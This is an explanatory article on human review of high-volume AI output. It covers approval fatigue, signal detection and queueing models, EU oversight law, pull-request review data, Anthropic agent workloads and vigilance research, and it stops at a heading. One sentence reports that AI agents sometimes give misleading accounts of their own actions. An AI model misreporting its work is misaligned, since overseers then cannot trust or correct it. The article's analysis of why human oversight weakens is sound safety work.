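# Human auditing of machine-speed AI output, and how growing trust weakens it

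## What a human check on AI output is meant to do

In human auditing of AI output, people check what an AI system writes, decides or does so that they can correct or stop anything faulty. They can check an output before or after it takes effect. Organisations audit AI-written customer letters and program code, European law requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems, and the companies behind the big chatbots advise users to double-check answers.

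Pilots and plant operators were supervising automatic controls decades before current AI, and much of the research on human checks comes from those fields. It includes Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), on operators whose skills fade as the machine takes over their work. People now have more output to check. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users facing long streams of intermediate steps that appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The speed gap is the difference between how fast AI produces output and how fast people can check it.

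People have hoped that a human check would do various things, such as make decisions fairer and handle unusual cases better. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say its main objective is to reduce risk, and they judge a check by how well it does this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight is effective when it has a tangible effect on outcomes. The EDPS adds that putting a person into the process is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes by itself.

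### Before, during and after

A person can approve an action beforehand, watch a system as it runs, or audit the finished output. A reviewer equipped for one of these jobs may not be able to do another well.

The earliest check is approval, where an agent about to delete a folder or send a payment asks for permission and waits for an answer. A refusal prevents the harm altogether, which matters because some effects can't be corrected later. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example of a decision that affects whether someone can take a flight, which may take effect before a reviewer has time to act. But approving well is hard, because the reviewer has to foresee what the action will do. That requires knowing the agent's plan and what it has already done, as well as the command on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues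 point out that every request calls for the judgement of an expert in the task, and that users who face many requests in a row develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading.

Watching a running system takes attention more than reading time. The person needs a live view of what the system is doing, enough experience to recognise when something is off, and a control that stops it. Staying attentive is difficult because there is nothing to do for long stretches. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching television on her phone. According to the EDPS, American accident investigators found that the distraction impaired her ability to act in time and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was supervising. Sterz and colleagues use the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles to argue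 that oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off, even if the job description requires them to pay attention.

Auditing finished output is the most comfortable of the three kinds of check for the reader, who can set the pace, reread and look things up. It also suits sampling, since nobody has to be present while the system works. A useful audit needs the material behind the output (the customer's file, the test results, the record of the agent's steps), because a coherent letter can still contradict the contract it describes. The reviewer also needs the power to withdraw or reverse what is wrong. The audit can still prevent harm if the organisation holds output back until someone has read it, but once an email has gone out, the audit can only limit the damage. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing output alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors,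 partly because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. That is a good argument for keeping records of the steps, though it doesn't make the other two kinds of check any easier to do at speed.

### What the reviewer needs

Time is the easiest requirement for organisations to work out in advance. The AEPD imagines a competent, well-equipped person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 21 pages a minute, a rate that no amount of training would make workable.

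A reviewer needs both information and competence, since a file is of little use to someone who cannot judge it. Reviewers may also have authority on paper that they cannot easily use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" because the person only seems able to make a difference. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes a maximum workload per shift and a formal right to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

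A reviewer with enough time, information, competence and authority must also want to find faults. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as someone with causal power (the means to change the outcome), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions.

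These conditions help explain why a check failed, but they are less useful for predicting how often checks will fail, which requires knowing the rate at which reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who overlooks a wrong figure lacked, strictly speaking, epistemic access at that moment, but may have caught the previous three.

### Counting what a check catches

Suppose an organisation's AI agents produce 10,000 letters, invoices and code changes a day, and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are faulty. Five reviewers each spend six hours a day reading these outputs, at three minutes apiece, so together they read 600 a day.

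Coverage is the share of outputs that a person reads at all, in this case 6%. If the reviewers pick at random, they can expect to have about six of the day's 100 faulty outputs in front of them. Detection rate is the share of those faulty outputs that they catch. The expected yield of the check is then a simple product:

faults caught = faulty outputs × coverage × detection rate = 100 × 0.06 × detection rate

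A flawless reader would catch six. Suppose instead that the reviewers catch 70% of the faults they read, and that they also mark 5% of the sound outputs as faulty. Each sound output marked as faulty is a false alarm, such as a correct invoice that a reviewer sends back because the discount looks too large. An average day would look roughly like this:

| | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
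| Never read | 94 | 9,306 |
| Read and flagged | 4 | 30 |
| Read and passed | 2 | 564 |

Most of the faulty outputs that get through were never read. Reviewers correctly pass 95% of the sound outputs, but there are so many more sound outputs than faulty ones that false alarms still outnumber real catches by about seven to one.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates two things that a detection rate on its own mixes up: how well a reviewer can tell faulty from sound, and how readily the reviewer raises a flag. With H for the detection rate and F for the share of sound outputs flagged, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

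d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, is the reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds apart. The criterion, c, is higher when the reviewer objects less readily. The reviewers in the example have a d′ of about 2.17 and a c of 0.56.

Suppose management asks the reviewers to be more suspicious, and their criterion drops to zero while their ability stays the same. The detection rate rises to about 86%, and the share of sound outputs flagged rises to about 14%. The reviewers catch five faults a day instead of four, but they raise about 83 false alarms instead of 30, and someone has to look into each one. A test that scores only the errors caught therefore rewards suspicion, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns, because a reviewer who flags everything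 gets a perfect detection rate without being any help.

The EDPS checklist suggests tracking the error detection rate and how often reviewers override the system. Override frequency is much easier to collect, but a low figure could mean either that the system is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. The detection rate would distinguish the two, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were faulty, and the organisation employs reviewers because it does not know that.

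### Looking too little, and believing too much

A reviewer can pass a faulty output in two different ways. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a reviewer who has seen several hundred correct invoices glances at the total on the next one and approves it, missing the wrong account number two lines below. Automation bias is following a system's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer showing this bias reads the whole invoice, notices that the contract gives a different rate, and approves the agent's figure anyway, assuming there must be a reason for the difference.

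Complacency means checking too little, while automation bias means following the machine against the evidence. The two need different remedies. A lighter workload may help a complacent reviewer, but a reviewer with automation bias has already looked and needs grounds for disagreeing and confidence that disagreement is welcome. A log that records only approvals will not show which problem occurred.

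Experiments don't always separate automation bias from complacency. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. Both experienced and novice readers were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. They had the contrary evidence in the image, so this looks like automation bias. But some may have stopped searching early because the suggestion was confident, and so never seen that evidence, which would be complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) observes that researchers had typically treated the two as independent, and proposes a single model for both. It also finds that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, which supports the EDPS checklist's advice that people should not have other tasks while doing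 oversight.

Some trust in the system is sensible, because a reviewer who reworks every correct output by hand wastes hours that could go to the doubtful ones. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), argue that trust guides how far people rely on automation when it is too complex to understand completely, and that problems arise when they fail to rely on it appropriately. Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is at the task in hand, which can differ from its average reliability. Suppose that 9,000 of the organisation's daily outputs are routine and contain 45 faults, while the other 1,000 are unusual cases and contain 55. The average fault rate is 1%, but an unusual case is eleven times as likely to be faulty as a routine one. A reviewer with calibrated trust would move quickly through the routine outputs and slow down for the rest. One who had learned only that the system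 is 99% right would trust it too much on the unusual cases.

### What European law expects

Two European provisions deal directly with the human check. The older, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer or bank cannot avoid the rule just by having a person sign off on the decisions. European guidelines from 2018, quoted by the AEPD, require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in another company's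 decision. A later EU proposal would have weakened Article 22, but the digital-rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* in early 2026 that member states' first compromise draft no longer contained the change.

How many outputs a person checks matters a great deal under this rule. If the 10,000 daily outputs were decisions on loan applications, carefully reading 600 would not help the other 9,400 applicants, because the decisions about them would still seem to be solely automated.

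The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so many everyday writing and coding agents fall outside it. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This is a broader use of the term that also includes some complacency. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

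None of this applies yet. The obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. That law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, last updated in October 2026, says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

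Neither article sets a minimum coverage or detection rate. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), a regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they should. The organisation with 10,000 outputs a day could give its five reviewers training, full authority and a stop button, and they might catch six faults a day or only one.

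## How fast output outruns reading time

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people may lose effective control of the machines they build because they act too slowly. For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver can notice the wall and react. Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine, but warned that they may do so only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless.

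After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, programs that learned to play checkers were clearly better than the people who had programmed them, and their tactics could be quite unforeseen. A stop button is not enough, because people also have to find out in time that they should press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

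### Too much to read, or too late to act

Fast output creates a volume problem when there is more of it than people can read, and a delay problem when an action is over before anyone can react. The bottle factory had a delay problem, because someone needed to notice sooner that the bottles weren't selling but didn't need to inspect every bottle.

A billing agent that sends an invoice every five seconds might start applying the wrong discount. If a reviewer opens the first wrong invoice the moment it goes out, takes three minutes to find the mistake and another two to stop the agent, 60 customers will already have a wrong invoice. Extra reviewers would hardly lower that number, because each would need about the same five minutes. Holding every invoice until someone approves it would prevent all 60 mistakes, but someone would then have to read every invoice.

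Delayed review does more harm when agents work together, since a second agent may already have booked the wrong payment before anyone reads the invoice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of such systems.

### How many faults escape

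Volume is easier to put into numbers. The faults that escape are those left over after the reviewers' catches:

faults escaping per day = outputs × fault rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

Suppose the five reviewers in the running example catch 80% of the faults they read, instead of 70%. The number of faults that escape is 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.06 × 0.8), or about 95 out of 100.

Better reviewers would change this very little, because 94 of the faults are in outputs that nobody reads. Hiring five more reviewers would reduce the number of faults that get through to about 90, while halving the agents' fault rate would reduce it to about 48, so improving the agents helps far more than improving the review. Reading every output at three minutes each would take 500 hours a day, which would require 84 reviewers instead of five, and they would still miss 20 faults.

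The formula assumes that reviewers choose outputs at random. Reviewers who know which outputs are riskier can catch more faults, which is one reason to sample carefully. But more faults escape as the agents speed up. If the agents produce 20,000 outputs a day at the same fault rate, the five reviewers still read 600 and catch about five faults, while the number that escape rises from 95 to 195.

### Skimming

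Reviewers with too much to read can spend less time on each output. How much this helps depends on how quickly faults become visible to a reader. The following is an illustrative model, with a curve chosen for its simplicity and not measured on real reviewers. If a reviewer reads an output for time t, the chance of catching a fault in it is

detection rate = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here exp is the exponential function, and τ (tau) describes how hard the outputs are to check. A reviewer who spends τ minutes on a faulty output has a 63% chance of catching the fault. Each further minute raises that chance by less than the one before. If a three-minute review catches 80% of faults, τ is about 1.86 minutes.

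The five reviewers have 1,800 minutes of reading time a day between them. They can spread it thickly or thinly:

| Outputs read | Time on each | Detection rate | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 minutes | 80% | 4.8 |
| 1,200 | 90 seconds | 55% | 6.6 |
| 3,000 | 36 seconds | 28% | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 11 seconds | 9% | 9.2 |

Skimming looks rather good in this table, since glancing at everything catches almost twice as many faults as reading 600 outputs properly. But the gains are running out. Because 1 − exp(−x) is always smaller than x for any positive x, the number of faults caught can never exceed

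fault rate × H/τ

where H is the total reading time. In the example the ceiling is 0.01 × 1,800/1.86, or about 9.7 faults a day. The number of outputs does not appear in this expression at all. With 100,000 outputs a day and 1,000 faults among them, the reviewers would still catch fewer than ten, however they divided their time. For a given fault rate, the organisation can raise the ceiling only by paying for more reading time or by making the outputs quicker to check.

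The model also overstates the value of skimming, because it assumes that reading is useful from the first second. In practice, a reviewer first has to open the file and work out what the output is for. If that takes 30 seconds, and three minutes still gives a detection rate of 80%, reviewers catch the most faults, just under six, by reading about 1,100 outputs for a little over a minute and a half each. Reviewers who tried to look at all 10,000 would have 11 seconds for each and would catch none.

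Some faults are also harder to spot than others. A reader who skims will probably notice a misspelt name but miss a figure that contradicts the contract. The log will still record that a person reviewed all 10,000 outputs, even if the review found almost nothing.

### Waiting for a reviewer

An organisation can forbid skimming and hold every output until someone has read it properly. Outputs then wait in a queue, and the wait depends on the reviewer's load, meaning the share of working time that the incoming outputs need. For one reviewer, with outputs arriving at random moments and reading times that vary a good deal, a standard result of queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) is

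average wait = average reading time × load / (1 − load)

If reading takes three minutes on average, the average wait for a reviewer who is busy half the time is also three minutes. It rises to 12 minutes at a load of 80%, 27 minutes at 90%, and nearly five hours at 99%. The wait grows so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle time in the morning to read output that arrives in the afternoon. Near full load, there are few quiet spells for clearing the backlog from a rush, so a manager who keeps reviewers busy every minute will get a long queue. Five reviewers sharing a queue would keep waits shorter at the same load, though waits would still climb steeply near capacity.

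When outputs arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the average wait grows without limit. The organisation's agents produce almost 17 times as much as its reviewers can read, so the backlog grows by 9,400 outputs a day. After a five-day week it reaches 47,000, enough to occupy the five reviewers for nearly 16 weeks. The organisation would soon have to limit how fast its agents work or let some of the output through unread.

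### What one company did with its queue

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can read and discuss before it becomes part of the product. Pull requests leave detailed records, so it is unusually easy to see how AI affects the number of changes waiting for review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI, and they did so in ten months. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

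The company coped mainly by moving review to machines. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. If those percentages and the volume figures start at roughly the same time, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The remaining human reviews also became less substantive. He et al. count a review as substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, and the share of pull requests with such a review fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change closely and found nothing to say. Still, it would be surprising if reviewers gave twice as many changes the same attention, and the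 flat number of commented reviews fits better with reviewers having a fixed amount of time for careful reading.

Human review also slowed down. For the same author, month and size of change, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework doesn't seem to explain the delay. Late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically, which probably hides part of the slowdown.

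One company's experience may be unusual, especially when its management has set a public target. But *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a similar pattern in data that Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91%. The average pull request was 154% larger, so the amount to read grew even more than the number of requests.

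### A week of Claude's output

By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour of staff time, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

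The ratio depends on what counts as an hour. Park explains that the study adds together the hours of an agent and any sub-agents it starts, including time spent generating text and using tools. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, so the total may include some shorter waits. Staff hours are headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week, which makes the ratio too high if people work longer than that. But the August figure also excludes agents that run without an employee directing them. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 notes in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that those agents do count towards an earlier milestone in the study, when the hours of all agents together overtook those of staff for the first time in March.

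Fortune reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. This is reassuring for human control, since an agent that waits cannot get far ahead of its supervisor. But waiting also slows the work, which gives a company a reason to let agents carry on without asking. One employee spoke of an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

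Agents' requests take effort to sort. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), an engineer complains that agents raise trivial and serious matters with the same urgency, like one child who wants a juice box opened and another who is bleeding. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as planning for other agents, reviewing their work and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions. An automatic classifier estimated these shares, which are of sessions rather than working hours, from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats.

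The study also works out how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token (the small piece of text a language model produces at each step). On these assumptions, 424 hours of reading corresponds to about 6.4 million words. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer reading around the clock could read about 40% of that. Reading all of it would take more than ten full-time readers per engineer, each working 40 hours a week.

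Probably nobody should read all of this. Some of it must be working notes or drafts that agents later replaced, and the totals don't separate these from text that matters. But even in finance, where the volume is a tenth as large, reading everything would take more than a full working week.

Some bottlenecks are easier to remove than human reading speed. Anthropic writes on its engineering blog that its daily code merges grew more than tenfold and overwhelmed its source control, the software that stores and combines changes. The company moved to its own system in five months, while its employees' reading speed presumably stayed at about 250 words a minute.

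### Why checking takes longer than reading

At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can follow a text but still has to check whether it is true. A 150-word invoice takes 36 seconds to read at that speed. To check it, the reviewer has to open the contract, find the agreed rate and compare the account number with the customer's file, which could easily take the three minutes in the running example. The reading hours at Anthropic don't include this checking time.

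Code is harder still to audit, because the effect of a change depends on code elsewhere. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reviews a product of which Claude now writes roughly 90%. The team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. Without one, a person reviewing a ten-line change may first have to work out what the surrounding parts do. The team also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code older than the change it was reviewing. In another case, a pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and someone who wanted to follow that exchange the next morning would have had a lot to read besides the final code.

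Ordinary documents can also take longer to read than to produce. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe New Zealand workplaces where people who know how to prompt an AI system produce reports on subjects they don't know well, then pass them to experts for a "sanity check". A plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to make. At 400 words a page, it takes 80 minutes to read, and the expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the work on an advanced draft has risen from about 20% to more than 80%.

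These percentages come from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, not from measured working time, so they are best read as describing how the job feels. The incentive is still easy to recognise, because someone can request another report in a few minutes and leave a colleague to spend an afternoon reviewing it. According to Tate and Yang, some reviewers can't keep up and "let it go". Staff cuts can make this worse. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang about a plan to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months and use AI to make up the difference.

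### Signs that quality has held up

More unread output would matter less if it contained few faults, and the available evidence from software is fairly encouraging. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code from the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to Park, they measured how much of it disappeared within 90 days, how much was lost to bug fixes, and how often someone explicitly reversed a change. They found no difference in the rates of deletion or reversal.

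Similarly, at the company that He and colleagues studied, reversals fell slightly as a share of all pull requests even as human review declined. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. In the Faros AI data, bug counts rose by 9%, far less than the number of merged changes did.

This counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is weaker evidence that the code has no faults. Someone has to notice a fault before they can reverse it, and people are less likely to notice one when fewer of them read the code. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have given its AI label to the safer changes. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis at Anthropic because the data are not public.

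At a constant fault rate, more output means more faults. By August 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each making about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. If the agents in the running example sped up by the same factor and stayed just as accurate, they would produce 50,000 outputs and 500 faults a day. The five reviewers, still reading 600 outputs a day with a detection rate of 80%, would catch about five of those faults, and the other 495 or so would go undetected.

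## Why people miss rare errors in a reliable system

The calculations so far used a fixed detection rate of 70% or 80% for reviewers. In practice, the rate tends to fall when faults are rare and the system is usually right. So when an organisation improves its agents, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining faults.

Psychologists have studied this problem in radar operators, baggage screeners, radiologists and pilots. Most of their experiments used pictures, lights and dials rather than letters or program code, so they are a better guide to what lowers a reviewer's detection rate than to the exact rate.

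### Watching a clock hand

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had every reason to pay attention, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

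In 1948, Mackworth published the results of a very dull task. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a pointer that moved round a blank white face, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Targets therefore made up 1% of the 1,200 movements, the same as the fault rate in the running example.

Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour. This fall in detection during a long watch for rare events is called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the drop at about 10% in the first 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. Shalev, however, calls the drop drastic. A half-hour break restored performance completely, and a telephone message after an hour urging participants to try harder did so temporarily. Warning participants that an aircraft was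 about to enter a danger zone made no difference.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, the loss in detection was small, came quickly, and was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He criticized the evidence harshly. None of the studies fully met his standards, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

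A person reading invoices has more varied work than a person watching a pointer and can usually set the pace. Both differences probably reduce the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decrement is worse when events come quickly, and several experiments with complicated displays found little or no decrement over several hours, though people still missed signals throughout. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the decrement in the Medline database but only four in real-world conditions. One of the four found a decline among radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes, while another, with 16 operators, found none.

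So we can't safely assume that an invoice reviewer's attention declines after half an hour. But each of the organisation's five reviewers reads 120 outputs in six hours. At a 1% fault rate, each would encounter about one fault every five hours, whereas Mackworth's participants had one skip to find every 100 seconds.

### When targets are rare

People miss rare things even when they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in "Rare items often missed in visual searches" (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools among other objects on cluttered backgrounds, a simplified version of screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

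People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments that found this effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage, and signs of cancer in mammograms and skin lesions.

Professionals also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare, as volunteers do when searching simulated luggage. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital screening service, where cancer is rare, over nine months (described in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*). Readers missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were positive, and missed only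 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they believed patients were waiting for results.

Some kinds of target can be much rarer than targets as a whole. Mitroff and Biggs studied this with data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

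An average detection rate can therefore hide a serious weakness. Suppose that one in ten of the organisation's faults is a wrong bank account number. This fault appears in one output per thousand, so a reviewer who reads 120 outputs a day sees one about every eight working days. The reviewer may be good at finding common faults, such as wrong discounts, and still miss most of the wrong account numbers.

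Some of these misses are slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people who seldom see a target fall into answering "nothing there" quickly, and that many of them notice the mistake and correct it if given the chance. An undo button is an easy way to give reviewers that chance, but it won't prevent every miss. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in a reply that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could correct their answers.

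### How a sensible observer misses nine faults in ten

Signal detection theory can explain missed errors without assuming that reviewers are tired or careless. In this theory, each output looks more or less wrong to the reviewer. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but some correct outputs look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer therefore has to choose how bad an output must look before they flag it.

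The best choice depends on how common faults are. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, the criterion that keeps the expected cost of mistakes lowest is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity. The detection rate H and the share of sound outputs flagged F then follow from the normal curve:

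H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad:

| Outputs that are faulty | Best criterion c | Faults caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. When faults are rare, a suspicious-looking output is still probably sound, so the reviewer needs much stronger evidence to justify flagging it.

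Six of the 600 outputs that the organisation's reviewers read in a day are faulty. With the criterion at zero, the reviewers would catch five of the six but wrongly flag about 94 sound outputs, making about 95 mistakes in total. With the best criterion for a 1% fault rate, they would make fewer than six mistakes, nearly all of them missed faults. Someone who approved everything unread would make exactly six, so careful reading with even the best criterion barely reduces the number of mistakes.

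The measure is wrong because failing to catch a payment to the wrong account is far worse than querying a sound one. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the 99 sound outputs for every faulty one. The best criterion then returns to zero and the detection rate to 84%, but false alarms rise too. The reviewers in the first example, who caught 70% of faults and flagged 5% of sound outputs, were behaving as if a miss were about 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

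Managers can unintentionally make reviewers less willing to flag possible errors. A reviewer who has to write a paragraph justifying every flag, or whose colleagues groan at each returned invoice, feels the consequences of a false alarm immediately. The same reviewer faces no consequences for missing an error if nobody traces it back to them.

### What people do instead

People miss more targets as targets become rarer, as the theory predicts, but the increase is smaller than predicted. An ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss 7% of targets when half the pictures contain one, as the volunteers in the 2005 experiment did. The same observer would miss 22% at a prevalence of 10% and 51% at 1%, while the volunteers missed 16% and 30%. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the volunteers' false alarms also matched the model when half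 the pictures contained a target, but it suggests that people raise their threshold for reporting a target by less than the odds alone would justify.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of the experiments. It is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, a very large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

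The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Most of the experiments used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, where a good AI system's error rate might be.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. Someone who is told 99 times in a row that they were right to report nothing learns to expect nothing the next time. Office reviewers seldom get feedback after approving a document, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for them.

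Without feedback, people can also make the opposite mistake and flag too much. In some experiments, volunteers sorting items into categories began to stretch the rarer category to cover milder cases. Similarly, an invoice reviewer who stops seeing wrong totals might start sending invoices back over their formatting. The reviewer would look diligent in a log because the number of flags held steady, but wouldn't catch any more wrong account numbers.

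### Cautious or not looking

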